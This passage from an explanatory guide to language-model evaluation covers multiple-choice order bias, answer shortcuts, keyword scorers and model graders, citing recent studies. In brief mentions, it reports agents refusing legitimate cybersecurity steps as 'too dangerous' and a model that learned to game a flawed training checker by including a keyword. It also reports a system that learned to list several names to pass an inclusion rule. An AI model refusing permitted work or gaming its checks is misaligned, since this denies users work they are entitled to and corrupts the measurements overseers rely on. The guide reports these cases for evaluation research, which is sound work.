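Stronger models flip their answers less often when the order changes. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, May 2026) tested six orders per item on three multiple-choice datasets. GPT-5.5 flipped on 9% of items, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model flipped on 79%.

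Some of these flips would happen even without reordering, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To measure this, Paruchuri and colleagues also gave two Gemini models the same order six times. They estimate that reordering accounted for roughly 51% to 75% of the flip rate on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Accuracy can hide flips, since a model that gets one item wrong when the options are reordered may get another right. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the variation in its accuracy between positions almost disappeared, but it still flipped on 53% of items.

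Researchers disagree about the cause. *GYROval* (2026) describes the size of the effect as well established and its direction as disputed. In an influential account, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that models favour particular letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this by hiding the questions, so that the answers would mostly reflect the models' biases, and replacing A to D with Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time whatever its label, which suggests that it was avoiding the position. But it chose the last option 31% of the time with digits and 48% with Cyrillic letters, so labels have some effect too.

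The remedy in either case is to balance the correct answers, as on a yes/no test. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and picks position j with probability qⱼ. When the correct option is in position j, the model succeeds with probability qⱼ. If each item appears once with the correct option in each of the four positions, the average is

(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 4 = 1/4,

because the four probabilities add up to one. Ovcharov's legal exam lacked this balance. The correct answer was A in 28.9% of its items, so a model that always answered A would have scored almost four points above chance.

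Shuffling each item's options once requires no extra model calls and, on a large test, removes most of the advantage a model can get from favoring one position. According to UK AISI, Inspect's `choice()` scorer tracks the shuffling, so the stored answer still matches the right content. Rotating every item through all four positions takes four times as many calls but also gives a flip rate. The evaluator can then average the scores or take the model's most frequent answer. The average is better for most purposes, because a user who asks a question once doesn't get the benefit of a vote. If a full rotation takes too many calls, rotating a random sample of items will give a reasonable estimate of the flip rate.

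### Choosing an answer and producing one

Choosing an answer is a different task from producing one, and this is a more serious problem that shuffling doesn't fix. In the half-life item, a model can rule out 1/3 and 1/6 using only the rule that whole half-lives leave a power of one half. It can then guess at random between 1/4 and 1/8, without working out that 24 days is three half-lives.

A model can sometimes pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to do this on several benchmarks, then tested it on items it hadn't seen, again without the questions.

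| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | After correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro asks about images, which the model didn't see either. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had already been revised to fix this fault. A model could do well on the original version by picking the odd one out among four options, so the revision cut each item to one right answer and one wrong one. The trained model could still tell them apart 83% of the time.

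These results don't prove that models take such shortcuts in an ordinary test. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not exploit the options when it can also see the question. They had also trained their model to answer from the options alone, using items from the same sources. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is above chance but well below the 41% it scored with training.

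Models can also use real knowledge to choose the right answer without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined what models wrote while answering from the options alone. The models often guessed the missing question and then answered it, and their correct answers relied less on shallow cues than their wrong ones did.

So we can't conclude that 41% of a model's MMLU-Pro score is fake, but a right choice is still weak evidence that the model could have produced the answer. Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond, keeping only questions that people judged to have a single clear answer without them. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model they tested got 60%.

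Ovcharov found that removing the items one model can guess doesn't stop stronger models from guessing many of the remaining ones. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options, without the questions, for 11,990 four-option items from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Haiku saw each item's options eight times in random orders, and Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 items he kept, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Favouring certain answer positions would have earned either of those two models only about 25%. Of the 18 models that had no part in the filtering, 14 did little or no better than their position preferences would predict, so this is mainly a problem with the strongest models.

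The exam had been public since July 2024, so those models might have memorised it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it, since knowing the law wouldn't reveal its wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably been trained on some of the exam. But when the question was hidden, it did no better on those items than on the others.

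A more likely explanation is that the models recognised real law. Each option in this exam is a complete legal statement. In one item, the correct answer is that a child under 14 may "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the civil code's wording. A reader who knows the code could choose correctly without seeing the question. Such an item tests knowledge of the law, but it can't show whether the model can apply it to the question. On another legal exam, LEXam, models scored at chance without the question. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing alone.

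### Checking a whole benchmark with BenchMarker

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, describe a tool that uses language models to look for three kinds of fault in multiple-choice items.

BenchMarker looks for shortcuts by showing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the options for each item and asking them to choose an answer and guess the missing question. It counts a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. A separate check searches the web for a copy of the item. In the last check, models apply 19 rules from education research for writing exam questions, such as having one correct answer and making every wrong option plausible.

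The tool's labels agree only moderately with human labels. The best chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing errors and 0.44 for copies online. Its percentages are therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging single items.

Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They found far fewer shortcuts than items that models could answer from the options alone. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of items this way, but only 6% of items counted as shortcuts after BenchMarker excluded those where the models had inferred the question.

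BenchMarker also found shortcuts in 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, whereas Chandak and colleagues' trained model did much better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The results can differ because a trained model can use any statistical difference between right and wrong options, including ones that an untrained model would never use. BenchMarker's figure is a better guide to how much shortcuts affect today's scores. The trained model's accuracy shows what could happen if developers trained their models on similar items.

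Writing errors were much more common. Every item in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke at least two of the 19 rules, and in seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of items broke at least two. Items from real student exams had fewer errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically.

Averaged across the benchmarks, models scored 75% on items with at least two errors and 84% on the rest. Some of the gap may exist because the badly written items are also harder in other ways. When Balepur and colleagues removed these items, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the items with shortcuts, or those found online, did not change the order.

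### Writing useful distractors

When each distractor matches a particular mistake, as in the half-life item, the builder can record those mistakes with the item. Similarly, GPQA's writers had to explain every wrong option as well as the right one, according to Wolfe. The evaluator can then count how often a model chooses each distractor. If most wrong answers to a group of decay problems match the result of one halving too few, the model probably has trouble counting half-lives. A reader can check this in the model's written working.

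Distractors that diagnose mistakes can also be easy to rule out. In the half-life item, 1/3 and 1/6 each correspond to a clear error, but neither is a power of one half. Replacing them with 1/2 and 1/16 would stop a model from eliminating options by their form, but the evaluator could then detect only miscounted half-lives, not whether the model had divided 8 by 24. A test for ranking models should use the replacements, while a test for finding errors can keep the original options.

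Adding options reduces the effect of guessing. For a model that knows 40% of the answers, matching the precision of 100 open questions takes about 183 four-option items or about 128 ten-option items. This works only if the extra wrong options are plausible. If a model can easily reject six of the ten options, its chance of guessing correctly is still 25%.

MMLU-Pro shows how hard it is to write many good distractors. It raised the number of options from four to ten, using distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by people and another model. BenchMarker still flagged implausible distractors in 17% of items, compared with 7% in MMLU. It also found that 22% of items appeared to have more than one correct answer, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The stored answer is "zero", but another option is "does not change", so a model can lose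 points for a correct answer.

Having a model rewrite the items isn't a reliable solution either. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 TruthfulQA items with a list of their writing errors and asked it to correct them. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error. Ovcharov rewrote the distractors in the judges' exam, and the score with the question hidden fell to 16.8%. A score that far below chance is also a flaw, because a model could score higher by avoiding the option that looks most like the right answer.

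### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test items were in a model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. Multiple-choice items are especially prone to contamination because many come from published exams, and students copy them onto flashcards and tutoring sites. BenchMarker searched for test items online and found 47% of those from TruthfulQA, 45% of those from MMLU and 24% of those from MMLU-Pro.

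Finding a test item online doesn't prove that a model trained on it or gained from it. On MMLU, models averaged 85% on the items BenchMarker found online and 75% on the others. The gap is consistent with memorisation, but the online items may be easier. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, models did slightly worse on the items found online. Asking a model to reproduce a hidden distractor, as Ovcharov did, gives more direct evidence of whether that model trained on the item. Shuffling the answer options offers little protection, since a model that remembers the text of the right answer can find it in any position. The safest course is to write new items and keep them private.

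A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their results are statistically indistinguishable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a saturation index, S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap among the top five models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is three times its standard error, S is about 0.0001 and the benchmark still separates the models well. If the gap is half its standard error, S is 0.78, which counts as high saturation.

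GPQA Diamond has only 198 items, so a model that scores 90% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A lead of two or three points over another model is therefore weak evidence that the first model is better.

Both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are now too easy to separate the leading models. In tests by Paruchuri and colleagues in May 2026, Gemini models scored about 93% on a sample of MMLU-Pro. When GPQA was new, experts scored 65% on its main set, and skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with access to the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher on the harder Diamond subset, with 86% on readable replies in the run with the short limit. By late 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, listed both tests as "legacy" evaluations. They can still show whether a small or specialised model has basic competence.

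A saturated test may still be useful in a different form. GPQA Diamond scores fall when the answer options are removed, which suggests that part of the ceiling comes from the multiple-choice format. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reuses solved items by having a judge compare two models' answers, though this helps less as more models solve the item. Wrong answer keys also make up a larger share of the remaining errors near the ceiling, so test builders should check the keys before making the test harder.

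### A checklist for a sound item

- The question is clear and has one definite answer even when the options are covered.
- Someone who knows the subject has tried to defend each distractor as correct and failed.
- Each distractor comes from a specific mistake, which the builder has recorded with the item.
- The options are similar in length, grammar and precision, so the right one doesn't stand out.
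- No option refers to other options, as "all of the above" and "both A and C" do. These fail when the evaluator shuffles the options or shows them separately.
- The correct answer appears equally often in each position across the test.
- Strong current models score near chance across the test when the questions are hidden. The builder repeats this check when better models appear.
- A web search doesn't find the item.
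- The prompt specifies how to give the final answer, and the length limit leaves room for the model to reach it.

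## Keyword-inclusion tests

A keyword-inclusion test passes a response if a target string appears anywhere in it. The model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list, so the test builder doesn't have to write distractors. As with a multiple-choice test, a program can score responses at little cost and get the same result each time. But because the program only checks for the string, a response can pass even if the model rejected the string or mentioned it in passing.

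### The basic rule and its relatives

UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* reproduces the code for Inspect's `includes()`, which converts the response and the target to lower case and checks whether the response contains the target. For example, if the target is "1/8", the response "After three half-lives, 1/8 is left" passes.

Short targets can produce false matches under this rule. A search for "no" matches "know" and "another", and a search for the letter B matches "because". A whole-word search avoids this by ignoring matches inside a longer word or number. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses whole-word search as its main lenient measure and treats plain inclusion as too permissive to support its conclusions.

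Inspect has several other scorers that compare text. Some use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, such as the words "The answer is" followed by digits.

| Scorer | What passes when the target is "1/8" | A right response that fails |
|---|---|---|
| `exact()` | The whole response is "1/8" | "The answer is 1/8" |
| `match()` | The response ends with "1/8" | "1/8 of it remains" |
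| `answer()` | The text after "ANSWER:" is "1/8" | "So 1/8 remains", with no such line |
| `pattern()` | The text that a regular expression picks out is "1/8" | Any wording the expression doesn't cover |
| `includes()` | "1/8" appears anywhere | "12.5%" |

A looser relative, `f1()`, gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the response's words that are in the target, and R is the share of the target's words that are in the response, the score is

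F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the target is "one eighth". The response "one eighth of it remains" has P = 2/5 and R = 1, so it scores 0.57. The response "one sixth" has P = R = 1/2 and scores 0.50. The wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one because the formula weights "one" and "eighth" equally.

Inspect gives a reply zero if it lacks the "ANSWER:" line, which can noticeably change a result. If 70 of 100 replies are right, 20 are wrong and 10 lack the line, accuracy is 70% under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, but leaving out the 10 would give 78%. Only `answer()` and `pattern()` attach the reason code that lets an evaluator report both figures. `includes()`, `match()` and `exact()` attach a code only to empty replies, so any other formatting failure looks like an ordinary wrong answer. If a model grader's verdict is unreadable, however, Inspect leaves the item out of the accuracy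 figure, because the tested model wasn't at fault.

### Errors on the half-life item

These six responses to the half-life question all get the wrong score from a plain search for "1/8".

| Response | Right? | Score | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12.5%" | Yes | Fail | Accept more variants |
| 1/8 in LaTeX, a typesetting code for mathematics | Yes | Fail | Compare values instead of text |
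| "1/80" | No | Pass | Search for whole words |
| "Not 1/8 but 1/6" | No | Pass | Score only a final line |
| "1/3, 1/8, 1/6 or 1/4" | No | Pass | Forbid the other fractions, or score only a final line |
| "1/8 has decayed, so 7/8 is left" | No | Pass | Score only a final line |

Researchers who use inclusion know that it can mark an answer correct even when the answer rejects the target. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, used inclusion as its main scoring rule, although the rule would credit "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the target was Edward Hopper. One of the tested models wrote long answers, so the researchers had another model read all of those answers in full.

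### What the repairs fix

A list of accepted variants can allow "12.5%" for one eighth, but the list is never complete, and a model might still write "one part in eight". Adding variants can also create false passes. If the builder adds "eighth", a plain inclusion test will accept "seven eighths". For numbers, Inspect's mathematical scorer handles most of these variants by comparing values.

Numeric comparison can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* states that the numeric option of `match()` won't accept "60%" for a target of 60, because 60% could also mean 0.6, so the evaluator has to list both forms. *Custom Scorers* gives an example scorer that takes the last number in a response and accepts it if it is within 1% of the target. For its sample question, 18 × 7, the scorer would accept 125 and 127 as well as the correct answer, 126. On the half-life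 item, with the target stored as 0.125, it would take 24 as the answer from "0.125 remains after 24 days" and mark the response wrong.

With a required list, a response passes only if it contains every string on the list. This suits questions with several parts, such as one that asks for both the number of half-lives and the fraction left. Each extra string rejects some incomplete answers but also some good ones. For example, if the list contains "three half-lives", a response with "3 half-lives" fails.

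A forbidden list fails any response that contains a listed string. If the correct answer is 1/8, a list of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/4 fails a response that gives every option, as well as "Not 1/8 but 1/6". It also fails the correct response "1/2 after 8 days, 1/4 after 16 and 1/8 after 24". Forbidden lists therefore work badly when the model writes out intermediate steps.

*Scientific Agents* (2026) describes three more general rules of this kind. The first rejects answers with negation words, the second those with alternatives or slashes, and the third those longer than 15 words. Together they rejected 31 wrong answers invented to fool the grader and kept 16 of 17 right ones. The slash rule would reject "1/8" itself, so a builder should check such rules before using them in a new test.

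The most useful fix is to require a fixed final line. The prompt tells the model to end with "ANSWER:" and the fraction, and the program compares only that fraction with the target. The model can then mention, reject or list any fractions in its working without affecting the result. This removes all four false passes in the table, though a lucky guess still passes. "ANSWER: 12.5%" still fails unless the builder has allowed for it, and so does a response that omits the line.

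The pattern that extracts the answer from the final line needs testing too. An example in *Scoring and metrics*, part of the manual for lm-evaluation-harness, another open-source evaluation tool, looks for "The answer is" followed by digits. It would extract only the "1" from "The answer is 1/8". The example also applies a second rule to the same responses, which is a good habit because rescoring saved text requires no new model calls. A wide gap between the scores from a strict rule and a loose one suggests a formatting problem. True accuracy can be higher than both scores, since both rules may reject a correct answer written as "12.5%" instead of "1/8".

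### How often string matching misgrades answers

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a language model for European languages, compares pattern-based extraction with human judgement. The test used three other models and 100 items from each of four benchmarks. The prompts specified the answer format "the answer is X". A person checked whether each of the 1,200 responses matched the reference answer. A program then scored the same responses with regular expressions, and model graders scored them after being given the reference answer. The table gives the correlation of each method with the human verdicts, where 1 is perfect.

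| Benchmark | Patterns, Llama 3.3 70B | Patterns, Qwen 3 32B | Patterns, Gemma 3 27B | Model graders, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

The published figures also show that the patterns never passed a wrong answer, but failed 128 of the 885 right ones (14%), and 28% of the right ones on GSM8K. For Llama on GSM8K, the person passed 92 responses and the patterns passed 57. With those totals, a correlation of 0.34 is possible only if the person also passed all 57. The same calculation gives the same result for every other model and benchmark in the comparison.

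These errors distorted comparisons between models, because Gemma kept to the requested format more closely than the others. On GSM8K, Gemma led Llama by 25 points when scored with the patterns, but by one point when scored by the person. On MMLU, it led Qwen by one point with the patterns, but trailed by five when the person scored the answers. Many of the errors came from bold type, italics and boxes around the answer. The EuroLLM team had taken its patterns from another project, so patterns written for these three models would probably have done better, but someone would have to revise them for each new model.

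More recent work also finds that strict text rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training. In one study, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. The checkers accepted 86% to 93% of the correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In another study, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

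*StudyBench* (2026), a test built on olympiad-level problems, reports an even larger loss. Its rules passed 739 answers and rejected 5,981, but a model grader then accepted 1,753 of the rejected answers as equivalent to the target. If the grader was right, the rules passed only 30% of the correct answers.

Fractions often cause errors in keyword tests because they can be written in several ways. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared a text rule with a person's labels on 120 answers. The person found 34 answers that stated a particular false value, and the rule found 24 of them. The ten it missed included answers that wrote a fifth as "one-fifth" or "20 percent".

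The loss is much smaller when answers are short names. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) scored a model on 529,939 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its program ignored capitalization, articles and punctuation and allowed near matches. Earlier work on samples suggested that a model grader would recover about 3% to 5% more answers.

Small details of a checker can determine whether it accepts a correct mathematical answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, then ran them through four widely used answer checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With one checker's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and even a full stop at the end could cause a rejection. Two settings of the same software disagreed on about half the answers. The percentages aren't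 error rates for a benchmark, because real models don't produce these variants equally often, but they show that a report should name the checker and its settings.

Xin also found that one checker passed some wrong answers because it accepted any number within 0.01% of the target. It accepted every off-by-one answer it could parse when the target was 10,000 or more, but rejected all off-by-one answers for smaller targets.

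### Searching transcripts for phrases

Evaluators also search test transcripts for keywords to find particular behaviours. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cybersecurity tasks on which models did unexpectedly badly. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents declining to take important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". They then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to estimate how common these refusals were.

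The search found a few cases, but reading the results showed that it wasn't good enough. The models worded their refusals differently, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Dubois and colleagues don't report how many refusals the search missed. They replaced the search with a model grader that reads the whole transcript, and they recommend running several detection methods side by side and reading the cases where they disagree.

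A keyword search can also produce false positives. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a program sorted the faults in school test questions by searching a model's comments for words such as "vowel" or "distractor". It assigned a category whenever a comment contained that category's words, even if the fault was something else. Its chance-corrected agreement with an independent set of labels was only 0.27, and the two sets matched fully on 14% of items.

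A correct answer has a limited number of forms, so a test builder can try to list them. The possible wordings of a refusal or a type of mistake can't be listed this way, so a phrase search can find examples but can't establish how many there are.

### When a system learns the rule

False passes become much more common if a system is trained on the rule that scores it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a component that chose between candidate answers. The researchers trained this component with labels that counted an answer as correct if the target name appeared anywhere in it, and the component learned to choose long answers that listed several names. Under a strict rule, the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of competing methods moved by a few points. Checking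 answer length would have revealed the problem, since 435 of the system's "correct" answers were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a simple baseline.

Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case from a controlled experiment. They trained a model using a checker that wrongly rewarded responses for containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A keyword rule that rarely passes wrong answers in an ordinary test can therefore still be unsafe as a training reward.

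### When to use a keyword test

Keyword tests work best when the target is a unique string that a model is very unlikely to produce without doing the task. In some cybersecurity exercises, for example, the agent has to break into a system and submit a secret code hidden there. Similarly, an evaluator can plant a random code in a long document and ask the model to find it. The target must not appear in the question, because a model could then pass by repeating the question.

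Names and numbers also work as keywords if the test builder lists their usual variants and scores only the final line of the response. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model may shorten to "FBI" or "F.B.I.".

Keyword-inclusion tests are the wrong method for grading explanations. If the question is why 1/8 remains after 24 days, the required keywords might be "half-life", "three" and "1/8". The response "The half-life is three, so 1/8 remains" would pass without explaining the result, while a clear account of repeated halving could fail because it used other words. These tests also can't give meaningful partial credit, because the number of keywords in a response doesn't measure how much of the problem the model solved. When the answer is code, running it is better than comparing text. In *Less Is More* (2026),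 a model wrote queries for a program-analysis tool, and 26.7% matched the stored query exactly, but 43.3% returned the right result.

Text rules can also serve as a first stage. Inspect's `cascade()` scorer runs a simple check first and sends only the responses that fail it to a more expensive grader, such as a model. UK AISI notes that this assumes the first check never passes a wrong answer. An exact match on a final line usually comes close to meeting this assumption, but plain inclusion doesn't. If the target is 1/8, for example, the response "Not 1/8 but 1/6" would pass and never reach the second grader.

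## Model-graded tests

In a model-graded test, a second language model reads each response and decides whether it is correct. This grader can accept "12.5%" or "one part in eight" without a list of variants. It can also grade explanations, which a keyword test can't. But it makes mistakes, so the test builder has to measure them before relying on the score.

### What the grader sees and how a program reads its verdict

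The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* describes how this works in Inspect. For each response, the software fills in a template with the question, the response, the item's target and grading instructions. For the half-life item, the target could be "1/8" or a sentence such as "The answer should say that one eighth of the substance remains." The default instructions are to reason about the response and then end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A program finds the last grade in the grader's reply and records a 1 or a 0. The evaluator can also allow partial credit, normally half a point.

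By default, Inspect has the model being tested grade its own responses if the evaluator doesn't name a grader. Setting the grader as "required" produces an error when none is named. The grader also runs with its provider's default randomness, so a borderline response may pass in one run and fail in the next. Setting the randomness to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it, and some models don't accept the setting while they are reasoning. Grading the same responses several times shows how much the verdicts vary.

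The evaluator can also use a panel of graders. Inspect then accepts a grade only if more than half of the panel gives it. If one of three graders gives an unreadable grade and the other two disagree, Inspect leaves the item unscored. A panel reduces random mistakes but not mistakes that all its members share.

### Matching, applying a rubric and judging without a reference

A grader's reliability depends heavily on how much of the answer the test builder supplies.

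Matching a response to a reference answer is usually the easiest task for a grader model, because it only has to check whether the two mean the same thing. For example, it can match "12.5%" to "1/8" on a question about radioactive decay without being able to answer the question itself.

Applying a rubric takes more interpretation. Suppose the rubric gives one point for finding that 24 days is three half-lives and one for the fraction. If a response reads "it halves on day 8, day 16 and day 24" without using the words "three half-lives", the grader has to recognise that it still earns the first point.

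Without a reference or a rubric, the grader has to solve the problem itself or find an error in the response. Chandak and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro and MATH, models' accuracy at judging proposed answers was close to their accuracy at producing answers, and smaller models were worse at judging. A grader is therefore likely to miss errors on questions it can't answer.

For some tasks, a reference answer makes grading harder. Suppose the task is to construct a network in which the shortest route between two points has a certain length. Many networks qualify, and a program can quickly check a response by measuring the route. Comparing the response with a stored list of valid networks would be much slower, and the list might be incomplete. Matching responses to stored answers also works badly for summaries, translations, proofs and code, which have too many good answers to store.

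### The agreement study

Chandak and colleagues compared these methods by checking how often each gave the right verdict on individual responses. They began with Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems, which a program can check reliably. The table gives each method's chance-corrected agreement (Scott's pi) with the program's verdicts on the model's written answers.

| Method | Scott's pi |
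|---|---|
| Taking the option with the highest probability as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching to a reference | 0.98 |

Having a reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. With a reference, the small Qwen3 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was almost perfect, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 made many more errors without one.

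The figure for multiple choice is low because a model's success at choosing an answer was a poor guide to whether it could write one, not because the program misread the letters. About 85% of the disagreements were false passes, where the model chose the right option for a problem it couldn't solve unaided.

MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so they hardly need a model grader. For answers in words, two of the researchers graded 800 open responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions. The responses came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The two researchers compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators, and accepted numerical answers within 1%. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options and whether it had only one correct answer.

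On the questions that passed both checks, small Qwen3 models given the reference agreed with a human grader almost as well as the second human did. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models did about as well as the second human. Graders without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were false passes.

These results show that models can match responses to a reference answer about as well as people can. They don't show that the verdicts are always correct, because the people also relied on the reference answer. If it is wrong, both the person and the model will reject a correct response. A grader without the reference answer might rightly accept that response, but the study would count its verdict as an error.

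The results also apply to a limited range of questions. The researchers first used DeepSeek V3 to remove MMLU-Pro questions that seemed to need their answer options, which cut the set from about 12,000 questions to 5,500. They then sampled 800 of these and kept 493, so well over half of MMLU-Pro was unsuitable. GPQA Diamond shrank from 198 questions to 126. Law, history and psychology questions became much rarer in the MMLU-Pro set. The study's evidence is therefore strongest for short answers in technical subjects.

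### Rankings and cost

Removing the options and grading open answers changed which models looked best. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the developers of the models that rose had tuned them for conversation, where users ask open questions.

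Rankings stayed highly stable whether the grader matching the answers was DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout or the small Qwen3-4B. The shift therefore came mainly from changing the task, so the open-answer ranking is the better guide for choosing a model for open questions.

Matching added little to the cost of a run. Llama 4 Scout agreed most closely with the human graders, and a run that used it as the grader cost less in total than a multiple-choice run.

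*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) puts the cost of grading 1,000 items at $10 to $50 for a model, more than $1,000 for people and about one cent for exact matching. These approximate figures come from earlier work, and the price depends heavily on the grader and the length of the responses.

### Later evidence on matching and rubrics

The finding on matching is supported by the later EuroLLM comparison, where model graders with reference answers agreed almost perfectly with a person. But matching has become reliable only recently. Chandak and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, was poor at it.

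Even the newest models agree less well when they apply a written definition. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three model graders decided whether each answer refused, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. The researchers had predicted that every pair of graders would agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77%. If the two verdicts were equally common, their chance-corrected agreement would be just 0.54. Applying even this seemingly simple definition requires judgment, such as deciding whether a mild suggestion counts as telling the user to be careful.

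The range of a numerical rating scale also affects the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average model rating agreed best with the average human rating on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. All three scales allowed fractions, so the number of available scores can't explain the difference.

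The best scale also varied by benchmark. On open-ended tasks such as judging summaries and conversations, the same model often gave inconsistent ratings when only the scale changed. The graders included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, an evaluator shouldn't compare a score of 4 out of 5 from one study with 8 out of 10 from another.

A rubric made of several yes/no questions may be safer than one overall rating. Dubois and colleagues say that splitting a complex score into simpler ones may improve reliability, although findings differ and builders should test this on their own task. They also warn that graders' ratings sometimes cluster at particular values, such as the two ends of the scale.

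### Writing the grading guidance

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, published advice on open-ended questions under its earlier name. Its questions typically produce responses of 100 to 400 words, so a single reference answer isn't enough. Experts instead write guidance for each question on what makes a response correct, partly correct or incorrect. The partly correct grade helps show when models are close to succeeding.

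The guidance must require what the question asks for. If the guidance requires two items from a list of five, the question must ask for two. The guidance also shouldn't contain extra facts. If the question asks only for the name of the UK prime minister and the guidance adds the date of the last election, a grader may mark down a correct response for leaving out the date.

Suppose the half-life question also asks for an explanation. The guidance might then read:

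- Correct: says that 1/8, or an equivalent amount, remains and explains that the substance halves three times.
- Partly correct: gives 1/8 without a valid explanation, or explains the three halvings but makes an arithmetic mistake.
- Incorrect: any other answer, including one that says 1/8 has decayed, or one that gives several final answers.

This guidance would be unfair with the original question, because a response of "1/8" would fully answer that question but get only partial credit.

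The Institute's example prompt tells the grader to treat the guidance as exhaustive, not to use outside information to mark a response correct, and to accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning. Forbidding outside information should make it harder for a plausible but wrong argument to get credit, but a correct response will fail if the expert didn't think of it. To find such gaps, the Institute has people or AI systems answer the questions, then revises the questions and guidance, usually over two or three rounds. If people find the responses hard to grade, the guidance probably needs more work.

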